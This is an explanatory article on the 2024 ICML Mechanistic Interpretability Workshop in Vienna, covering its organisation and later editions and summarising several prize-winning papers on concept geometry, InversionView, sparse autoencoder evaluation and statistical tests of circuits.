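# The First ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (Vienna, 2024)

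## How the workshop was organised and what it was for

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network, change some of them, and see how this affects its behaviour. On Saturday 27 July 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large yearly meeting of machine learning researchers, hosted a one-day workshop on the subject. It took place in room Lehar 1 of Messe Wien, an exhibition and congress centre in Vienna.

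A workshop at a conference like ICML is a smaller meeting on a single topic, held after the main programme. Outside researchers propose it and do most of the work of organising it. In its call for proposals, ICML (2024) made organisers responsible for the content, the publicity and the running of the day. ICML (2024) reported 30 workshops that year and over 2,600 papers at the main conference.

### The basic ideas

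A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text, using the vectors from the layer below. Each of these vectors is called an *activation*. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change with the text. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still not know what they represent.

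A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, with the activation lying further along that direction the more strongly the property holds. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength.

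If all these directions had to be at right angles to one another, a network whose activations are 1,000 numbers long could hold at most 1,000 features. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but one can draw three arrows on it at 120 degrees to each other. If each arrow represents a feature, measuring the strength of one also picks up interference from the other two (minus half of each one's strength), which does little harm as long as the three features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Superposition would make networks harder to interpret, because a single number in the activation would depend on several unrelated features.

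A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to pull the features apart again. In a common version it turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂, a sum of directions of length one from a learned dictionary, each weighted by its strength. Training minimises

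‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, which in practice pushes most of them to zero, so each activation is reconstructed from only a few dictionary directions. Researchers hope that each direction is one feature, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because no term measures whether a direction means anything.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one particular behaviour. The standard small example is the completion of a repeated pattern. Given the text ABABA, a language model will predict B. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a mechanism for this in 2021. It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another:

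1. A head in an early layer writes into the activation at each position which token came just before. After this step the activation at each B also encodes that an A preceded it.
2. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, acts at the final A. It searches for earlier positions that an A preceded, finds the two Bs, and copies what stands there into the prediction.

The same two steps will complete a rare surname that has already appeared once in a document.

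The usual way to check that a given head really does this is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation from one run of a network with that from another run to see whether the output changes. For example, a researcher can run the model on ABABA and on ACACA, which it should complete with C, then repeat the first run using the induction head's output from the second. If the prediction flips from B to C, the head carries the copied token. The choice of the second text matters a good deal. Patching the early head between these two texts would change almost nothing, because in both of them an A precedes the token to be copied, and a careless researcher might conclude that the early head plays no part. With CBCBA as the second text, the early head's output differs. Patching it into the first run removes the record that an A came before each B, so the induction head finds no match and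 the model's confidence in B should fall. Much of the argument in the field is about *faithfulness*, how well an explanation matches what the network computes, and small decisions like this one can determine whether an explanation appears faithful.

### The organisers and their reasons

Seven people organised the day. The website of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) lists them with their posts at the time:

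- Fazl Barez, research fellow at the University of Oxford
- Mor Geva, assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and visiting researcher at Google Research
- Lawrence Chan, PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley
- Atticus Geiger, of the Pr(Ai)²R Group
- Kayo Yin, PhD student at Berkeley
- Neel Nanda, research engineer at Google DeepMind
- Max Tegmark, professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)

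The conference's listing, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* by Barez, Chan and colleagues, has only six names and leaves out Geiger, who also sat on the panel.

One of the organisers' two reasons for holding the workshop was that companies were deploying ever larger models while "we still know concerningly little" about how the models do what they do. That makes it hard to rely on a model in a high-stakes situation, and hard to work out what has gone wrong when one misbehaves. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, from spring 2024, makes a similar case at greater length, in the hope that such understanding could help prevent catastrophes as AI systems grow more powerful. It also lists risks, including that a better understanding of models could help people build more capable ones.

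The organisers also wanted to bring researchers from industry and universities together to compare recent results and clarify what the field was for. The two groups had been working in "relatively disparate circles", with slightly different notation and terminology. In the call for papers, for example, the organisers listed interchange interventions, causal tracing, path patching, patchscopes and causal scrubbing under activation patching. Different groups had developed these related techniques under different names, so a newcomer could easily read two papers on nearly the same experiment without noticing.

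The organisers were fairly open about how much was unsettled. Their proposed topics included "interpretability illusions", which are explanations that look convincing but are wrong, and the unintended side effects of editing a model's internals, which seemed to get worse in larger models. They repeated the complaint that the field picks toy tasks that happen to work out. They asked instead for cases in which mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" on a real task, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), against strong baselines, meaning simpler or established methods such as fine-tuning. They also asked whether circuits and features are the right way to think about models at all, which is unusual for a call for papers because most of the submissions would rest on those concepts.

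The last of these doubts persisted. In a later survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai, Tegmark and colleagues still held that the field's methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements before many of the benefits could be realised.

### How the organisers chose the papers

Authors could submit a short paper of up to four pages or a long one of up to eight. References and appendices had no page limit, but reviewers did not have to read them. Submissions opened on 12 May 2024 and closed on 29 May, and authors were to hear the outcome on 23 June, which left under four weeks for reviewing. The review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Reviewers were to judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop.

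The workshop was also non-archival, meaning it published no formal proceedings. An author could present a paper in Vienna while another conference was reviewing it, or submit it elsewhere afterwards. The organisers excluded only work that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already published or accepted. Rules like these encourage people to submit recent and unfinished work, which is much of the purpose of a workshop. They also make acceptance weaker evidence that a result is sound than acceptance at the main conference.

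Besides ordinary research papers, the organisers welcomed rigorous negative results, open-source software, trained models, datasets, coding tutorials, position pieces, and "distillations", which are clear accounts of ideas that the original papers had explained badly. They were open to these formats because they credited much of the field's rapid growth to free tutorials and easy-to-use code. In the comment thread *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?*, a commenter advised a prospective author to write so that a researcher in the field would want to use the library, with examples of things that used to be hard and had become easy, and named several existing packages that the paper ought to discuss.

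The organisers received over 140 submissions and accepted 93, about two-thirds, compared with 27.5 per cent at the main conference. They set aside $1,750 for prizes. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won $1,000, *InversionView* won $500 and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* won $250. Two further papers, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, received honourable mentions without prize money.

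### The day itself

The programme started at 9:00 with a welcome and a talk by David Bau. An hour of oral presentations followed, then half an hour of spotlights (very short talks) and an hour of posters. The panel, with Naomi Saphra, Geiger, Stella Biderman and Arthur Conmy, ran for the hour before lunch. There were more spotlights at 14:00 and a second hour of posters at 14:30. After coffee, Asma Ghandeharioun spoke at 16:00 and Chris Olah, by video link, at 16:30. An invitation-only social began at 18:30.

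The programme lasted six and a half hours, not counting breaks. Accepted papers took up four hours, the three invited talks an hour and a half, and the panel one hour. Most of the day therefore went to new work, and if the organisers' efforts to attract beginners succeeded, a good part of it was by people at the start of their careers. The conference recorded everything except the poster sessions. The early plans also included a talk by Jacob Steinhardt and a hands-on tutorial in TransformerLens, a software package for looking inside language models, but neither appears in the final timetable.

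By one account the room filled up and some people could not get in.

### How far it was the first

Nanda announced the event online, in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), as "the first academic Mechanistic Interpretability workshop", though the word "first" needs some care. He called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy as an academic field, meaning that the acceptance had come before the workshop.

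Researchers who study language models had been meeting on closely related questions for years. BlackboxNLP, the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP (natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language), has run since 2018 alongside a major NLP conference. Its ninth edition, BlackboxNLP (2026), took place in Budapest on 29 October 2026. Its organisers ask what representations and computations models learn, which is hard to distinguish in principle from the Vienna workshop's question. The two workshops differed largely in name and in the community that had formed around the term "mechanistic interpretability".

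The Vienna workshop was also not the first meeting to use the name. Tegmark's university, MIT, hosted a conference on mechanistic interpretability on 6 and 7 May 2023, with posters and hotel rooms for attendees (MIT, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*). Its scope was loose enough to include Omohundro's talk *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), which argued for keeping advanced AI safe by mathematical proof, a different aim from reverse-engineering a trained network. In the same summer as the Vienna workshop, researchers in the north-eastern United States set up a one-day regional meeting open to people from universities and companies (NEMI, *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, 2024).

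Nanda's phrase is accurate if it means the first workshop under this name at a major academic machine learning conference with an open call and peer review. The workshop did not mark the start of academic research into the insides of neural networks. The organisers' complaint that academia and industry worked in separate circles suggests that academics were already studying the subject.

### The workshops that followed

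The second edition was held at NeurIPS 2025, the other large machine learning conference with a broad scope. Nanda's call for papers for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anything that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", a definition that covers most of what BlackboxNLP does. Long papers could now be up to nine pages. Over 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's abstract for the third edition.

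That third edition returned to ICML, in Seoul, and had to compete for its place. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that they had 247 proposals, against about 150 the year before, and room for 44. They cut the list to about 70 and then compared proposals on similar topics side by side, considering, among other things, whether to let an established group run its workshop again or give the topic to a new group. ICML's programme lists the workshop in Hall C on 10 July 2026, from 8:00 to 17:00, and names Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno as organisers, neither of whom was among the seven organisers in Vienna. The organisers planned the programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" to the field.

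Stella Biderman, a panellist in Vienna, says the Seoul workshop received 800 submissions and accepted just under 200. By her figures, submissions had grown more than fivefold in two years, and the acceptance rate had fallen from about two thirds to about a quarter, close to the main conference's rate in 2024.

Some of that growth has little to do with interpretability. The jump in workshop proposals shows that ICML as a whole was growing, and the workshop's entry rules had also loosened. The Vienna rules had excluded papers already accepted by the main ICML conference, but the organisers invited such papers in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). Even so, these two causes alone seem unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

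Several workshops at once have also begun to cover the subject. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its December meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. One of the Sydney workshops, "Interpretability as a Science: Toward Rigorous Foundations for Understanding LLMs", is scheduled for 11 or 12 December.

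## Three prize-winning papers on what models represent

Three of the five prize-winning papers in Vienna are about what the vectors inside a network represent. In all three, it is hard to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, because nobody has a list of what a language model represents.

### Concepts as directions

The first prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that features, or "concepts" in the paper's terms, are directions. It makes this idea precise at the end of the network, where the mathematics is simple. By that point, the model has turned the text so far into one vector, λ. The model also has a fixed vector γ(y), called the *unembedding*, for each token y in its vocabulary. The inner product λ · γ(y) is the token's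 score, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Adding a vector v to λ therefore changes each token's score by v · γ(y), whatever the text was.

Park and colleagues define a concept's direction by the effect of adding it to λ. A vector represents *animal* if adding it makes animal words more probable without affecting concepts that vary independently of animals. It should also preserve finer distinctions among animals, so the odds of a mammal against a bird should stay the same.

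The angles between such vectors mean nothing at first. One can stretch the space of unembeddings and shrink the space of λ to match, and every probability stays the same while the angles change. The authors therefore fix the coordinates with a *whitening* transformation,

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

after which the unembeddings vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary. They chose it because, by their earlier theory, concepts that vary independently (such as a person's sex and the language of the text) should then lie at right angles.

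The prediction about hierarchies follows from the definition. Adding v(animal) must not change the odds between two animals, so v(animal) has the same inner product with every animal token. Its inner product with every non-animal token is also constant, and the origin is chosen to make that constant zero. The difference v(mammal) − v(animal) represents being a mammal rather than some other animal. Adding v(animal) must not affect that distinction, so in these coordinates v(animal) is at right angles to the difference.

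A made-up model with three dimensions shows how this works. Let v(animal) = (2, 0, 0), v(mammal) = (2, 1, 0) and v(bird) = (2, 0, 1), and give the tokens *dog*, *eagle* and *chair* the unembeddings (2, 1, −4), (2, −4, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The scores then change as follows:

| Vector added to λ | dog | eagle | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(animal) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| v(mammal) | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| v(bird) − v(mammal) | −5 | +5 | 0 |

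Adding v(animal) raises the odds of both animals relative to the chair without changing the odds between the two animals. Adding v(bird) − v(mammal) = (0, −1, 1) swaps mammals for birds, and this vector's inner product with v(animal) is zero. The vectors for mammal and bird are far from perpendicular because both contain v(animal). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

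The theory also covers categories with several members, such as mammal, bird and reptile. If the model can give these any mix of probabilities, it can raise one without changing the ratio of the other two. That would be impossible if the three vectors ended on a single line, so their endpoints must form a triangle. With four members, the endpoints form a tetrahedron. The general term for these shapes is *simplex*.

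### The test on WordNet and the objection to it

WordNet is a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 of its concepts in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. When they fitted a concept's vector on 70 per cent of its words, the other 30 per cent lay about as far along it as the theory predicts, and random words lay near zero. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between particular pairs of words often changed by a factor of two or three.

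The main test was the cosine between v(parent) and v(child) − v(parent), which should be zero. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, for verbs in Gemma, and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, but it was not close to zero without whitening.

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics ran the original paper's code on a list of emotions and on five categories of random words. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Both sets of words gave plots much like those for animals, with right angles and simplices. In a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they got the same shapes from random, untrained unembeddings.

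Their explanation is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by about 0.02, and whitening spreads the tokens out as far as possible. Once the tokens are perpendicular, any made-up hierarchy passes the test. Suppose tokens a, b and c, each of length one, are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their difference is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The right angle appears simply because the parent's word list contains the child's. Simplices are just as easy to produce, since a handful of random points in so many dimensions will almost always form one.

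Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version of the paper added several. One shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which destroys the meaning but keeps the word lists. The shuffled vectors also passed the test, as the critics' argument implies. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its tokens, so that a parent's list no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real unembeddings but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones, a large gap in a space with so many dimensions. This is the best evidence in the paper that the angles depend on meaning.

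Another new control replaces the parent with a random concept. The cosines came out far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that high dimension alone could not explain their result. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting any vector from a perpendicular one of equal length gives a difference whose cosine with the subtracted vector is about −0.7. Park's reply offered no similar control for the simplices, and the later conference version puts the simplex result in an appendix. Park and colleagues presented the revised paper at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference, as an oral, a format reserved for the top 1.8 per cent of submissions.

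A more recent paper, Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), explains where the angles come from. Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted curve, each extra step between two words in the hierarchy cuts this association to about 29 per cent of its previous value. From this decay alone, they derived word vectors whose main directions first separate plants from animals and then split each group further, for example into birds and fish. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2B and in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence. The same statistics also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-zero cosines. The geometry therefore seems to be real, but it is poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

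The prize-winning method also works only at the last layer and for concepts that single tokens can express. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, extended the hypothesis to words of several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and names such as Babe Ruth. They fitted linear maps between the activations for a thing and its parent category, then tested the maps on held-out branches of the hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, counting only facts that the model already got right, the maps identified the correct parent for 52 per cent (research topics) to 93 per cent (organisations) of test items.

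They also edited the activations while the model ran. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now preferred Germany. Such edits worked in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. After one edit, the model preferred to call Hank Aaron a soccer player, but it still preferred to call LeBron James a basketball player. These edits are better evidence than angles that a model uses the directions, though the success rates are modest. On examples that all four of their models knew, the rate for the largest, Qwen3 14B, fell to 12 per cent for both research topics and organisms.

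### Reading an activation from the inputs that produce it

Park and colleagues had to choose their concepts before looking for them, as does anyone who uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. In *InversionView*, the second-prize paper, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that doesn't require guessing in advance which concepts to look for.

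Their idea is that an activation encodes whatever is common to all the inputs that produce it. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" lead to the same activation at some point in the network, and sentences about other people do not, then that activation encodes that the subject is John and nothing else. Since two inputs rarely give exactly the same vector, the authors allow a small distance ε. For an activation z they look for the set

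{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces and D is a measure of distance, such as ‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so they train a second network to propose candidates:

1. They run the model under study on many inputs and store its activations together with the inputs.
2. They train a *decoder*, a small language model, to write out the input when it receives the activation and a label for the place it came from.
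3. To interpret a new activation, they give it to the decoder and sample many inputs, adding some noise to make the samples more varied.
4. They run every sample through the original model, measure how far its activation lies from z, and sort the samples into those within ε and those outside.
5. They read both groups. A property that all the close samples share is one that the activation encodes, and whatever varies freely among them is information that the model has dropped at this point.

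Because of the fourth step, a bad guess by the decoder does no harm. But if the decoder never proposes some kinds of input, the remaining samples could have more in common than they should, making the activation seem to encode more than it does. The authors checked for this by enumerating the inputs in one of their tasks and writing counterexamples by hand. The choice of ε is a weaker point, because they adjusted it until the samples showed coherent concepts, which leaves some room for wishful interpretation.

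Their most detailed case is a small model that adds three-digit numbers. It has two layers with four attention heads each, reads sums such as 362+405=767 one character at a time, and gets 98 per cent of them right. They looked at the "=" sign, where the model must predict the first digit of the answer. For one query, all the close samples for the first head had 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits, in either order, while the other digits varied. So this head encodes the hundreds digits. For the fourth head, the close samples shared the tens digits 1 and 6, or digits near them. After the network had added the outputs of all four heads, the close samples still had 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits, but their tens digits mattered only in whether they produced a carry.

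The authors then confirmed these routes with activation patching, using sums in which they had changed the digits in one place value. Patching the fourth head, for example, made no difference when only the hundreds digits had changed.

The analysis also explained the model's mistakes. In 347 + 455 = 802, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the carry from the ones. A model that ignored that carry would write 7 instead of 8. The circuit does not reliably move this information to the "=" sign, and Huang and colleagues found that this gap accounts for all of the model's errors. About 4.5 per cent of sums have tens digits that add up to 9 and a carry from the ones, so the model must still get more than half of them right. One head also encodes the tens digits in a way that researchers would be unlikely to think of training a probe for. It usually encodes the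 two digits separately, but when they add up to 9 it encodes only their sum, so 7 and 2 look the same as 5 and 4.

The other case studies were:

- **Counting letters.** A small model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Its first layer does the counting, and its second passes on the count while mostly dropping which letter it was.
- **Indirect object identification.** GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out the roles of 26 heads in this task with a series of purpose-built experiments, and InversionView gave a different reading for only three of them.
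- **Recalling facts.** This was a preliminary study of some heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

That last model was the largest they tried, and it was small by 2024 standards. The method needs a new decoder trained on relevant inputs for each task, and someone has to read the samples. Claude 3 read them for the addition model and identified the main point in almost all cases. Patchscopes, a related method by the workshop speaker Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, avoids training a decoder by patching the activation into an existing language model.

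### Board games as an answer key

Sparse autoencoders also work without a list of concepts chosen in advance, but they provide no way to tell a good dictionary of features from a bad one. Park and colleagues warned that an autoencoder may fail to separate the vectors for animal, mammal and bird because they point in such similar directions. For ordinary language, researchers could not check a dictionary's quality directly, so they relied on indirect measures, mainly how few features are active at once and how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

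In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, which received an honourable mention, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The Othello model was trained on 20 million random games and the chess model on 16 million human ones. Neither model was given the board, but the chess model's next move is legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and earlier researchers had recovered the position of the pieces from both models' activations with linear probes. The models thus represent the state of the board, which researchers can also compute exactly. It gives 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello.

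The researchers trained over 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is on) with recall (how often the feature is on when the property holds).

*Coverage* measures whether single features match single properties. For each property, such as a knight on f3, one finds the feature that detects it best and takes that feature's F1 score, then averages over all properties:

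coverage = average over properties g of [ max over features i of F1(feature i, g) ].

*Board reconstruction* measures how well all the features together can be used to reconstruct the board position. On 1,000 games, the authors identified every feature that was at least 95 per cent precise for some property of the board. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any feature identified for it was active, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

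The best results were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is a control, and its low scores show that the autoencoders pick up something the models learned in training. The first version of Park and colleagues' paper could have used a similar control. The probes had the advantage of being trained on the right answers, but their near-perfect scores show that the information is in the activations and that the autoencoders miss part of it.

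The gap between low coverage and high reconstruction suggests that the autoencoders often split what a person would call one property into several narrower ones. For example, a feature that activates in a fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no others, has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.33. Five such features, each covering a different fifth of those positions, could still reconstruct the knight's place perfectly.

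Autoencoders with 8,192 features also did clearly better than those with 4,096 on the new scores, a difference the older measures missed. The paper then used the scores to test a new training method, *p-annealing*. The usual penalty is proportional to a feature's strength f, which pushes all strengths below their proper values. P-annealing replaces f with f^p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that a strength of 4 incurs a penalty of 4 at the start and only about 1.3 at the end. The penalty then depends mostly on whether a feature is on at all. Autoencoders trained this way matched the coverage of gated autoencoders, a rival design that needs 50 per cent more computation per pass.

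Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work. Because they chose the properties themselves, an autoencoder would get no credit for finding a real feature they hadn't thought of. A good score on chess also doesn't show that an autoencoder is useful for anything. Researchers still use board games as a testbed. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which cites the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, is about detecting rule violations in an Othello model.

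The main benchmarks since then use ordinary language models. In 2025 Karvonen and a larger group released SAEBench, which scores autoencoders on eight measures, including practical tasks such as removing specific knowledge from a model. They found that better results on the old indirect measures did not reliably predict better results on the practical ones. AxBench, released the same year by Wu, Arora and colleagues, is closer to the "fair fight" that the Vienna organisers had asked for. It compares ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of steering the model's output towards it. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at both, and writing the request into the prompt steered the model best.

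## Two prize-winning papers on testing explanations

Karvonen and colleagues could use chess to check features against known answers, but researchers who propose a circuit usually have no known answer to check it against. Instead, they intervene on the network to show that the behaviour disappears when they patch the circuit, or survives when they patch everything else. Either result can come from components that are not the mechanism the model uses. A large enough random piece of a network may preserve the behaviour, and damage to a general-purpose component can disrupt almost any task. The organisers had asked on the workshop's ICML page which of several competing measures the field should use to validate its explanations. The third-prize paper proposes statistical tests for circuits, and one of the honourable mentions is about causes that interventions fail to find.

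### Three criteria for a good circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks that process each position in the text separately), and its edges carry one node's output to another's input. A circuit C is a subset of the edges. To run C alone, the researchers replace the values on all other edges with zeros or with values from a corrupted input in which key words differ. To knock C out, they replace only the values on C's edges.

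An ideal circuit performs the task as well as the full model, is necessary for the model to do the task, and has no superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues test for each property with the null hypothesis that the circuit has it. A null hypothesis is a claim that one accepts provisionally and rejects only if it would make the data very unlikely (here, under 5 per cent), so a rejection reveals a flaw in the circuit.

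*Equivalence.* Let s(C, x) and s(M, x) be the scores of the circuit and the full model on input x. The null hypothesis is that each beats the other about equally often:

|P(s(C, x) > s(M, x)) − ½| < 0.1.

The test finds the share of inputs on which the circuit outperforms the model, and the test statistic is that share's distance from ½. A rejection means the circuit and the model do not perform equally well. Because the test ignores the size of the differences, a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the other half passes.

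The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the scores with the circuit knocked out are statistically independent of the full model's scores. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures both linear and non-linear dependence. The researchers compare its value with the values they get after shuffling the model's scores among the inputs. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the rest of the network still has some of the information relevant to the task.

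*Minimality.* Removing an edge e from the circuit changes its score by an average of

δ(e) = average over inputs x of |s(C, x) − s(C without e, x)|.

To decide how small a change is negligible, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, assume it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. For an edge e in the circuit, the null hypothesis is that e matters more than 90 per cent of these added edges, and the test statistic is the share of them that matter less than e. Rejecting the null hypothesis for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, means that the circuit contains an unnecessary edge.

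They tried the tests on six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights, so the true circuit is known in advance. Other researchers had discovered the remaining four in trained models.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Built in | pass | pass | pass |
| Computing the proportion of x's | Built in | pass | pass | pass |
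| Induction (completing repeated text) | Discovered, 2-layer model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next argument of a Python function) | Discovered, 4-layer model | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | Discovered, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19") | Discovered, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The discovered circuits outperformed their full models on 3 per cent (induction) to 24 per cent (indirect objects) of inputs, well under half. The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is doubtful because an appendix to the paper lists the circuit among those that are not minimal.

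A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a test on little data seldom rejects anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw. The induction circuit passed and the indirect-object circuit failed, although the measured dependence rounded to 0.001 for both. The induction data contained only 40 passages of text, so that circuit may have passed partly because there was too little data.

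A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. Shi and colleagues also compared the discovered circuits with random ones, and the two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. But the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

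Strangely, knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs. This didn't happen when the researchers used zeros instead, so the size of a knockout effect depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit. Shi and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS later that year.

### Causes that interventions miss

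Tests of this kind rely on the idea that removing a component shows what it contributes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to the *counterfactual account* of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. David Hume proposed a version in 1748, and David Lewis made it precise in 1973. Activation patching applies the same idea to the components of a network. Mueller argues that this approach fails in two predictable ways.

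The account misses redundant causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

1. A throw caused the shattering only if the bottle would have survived without that throw.
2. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle.
3. Without Billy's throw, Suzy's rock would still have shattered it.
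4. So neither throw caused the shattering, which is absurd.

The same thing can happen with two neurons whose combined effect is capped. Let their activations be a₁ and a₂, and the output be y = min(10, 10a₁ + 10a₂).

| a₁ | a₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both neurons are on, removing either one leaves the output at 10, so a search that tests one component at a time discards both. Removing both lowers the output from 10 to 0. Without the ceiling, removing either neuron would lower the output from 20 to 10, and the search would find them.

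This example is also a problem for the three criteria of Shi and colleagues. A network with this sort of redundancy has no ideal circuit, because no circuit in it can meet all three. A circuit containing only the first neuron gives the right output and has no spare parts, but the network does just as well without it. If the circuit contains both neurons, the behaviour is localised in it, but either one could be removed without changing the output.

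In a variant called *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit the bottle only if hers had not. Language models contain cases like this. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy the indirect object into the prediction, and backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers.

The other failure concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives.

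1. Without the boulder, the hiker would not have ducked.
2. With the boulder on its way, the hiker would not have lived without ducking.
3. If dependence carried along the chain, the hiker's survival would depend on the boulder.
4. But the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder, so dependence does not always carry along a chain.

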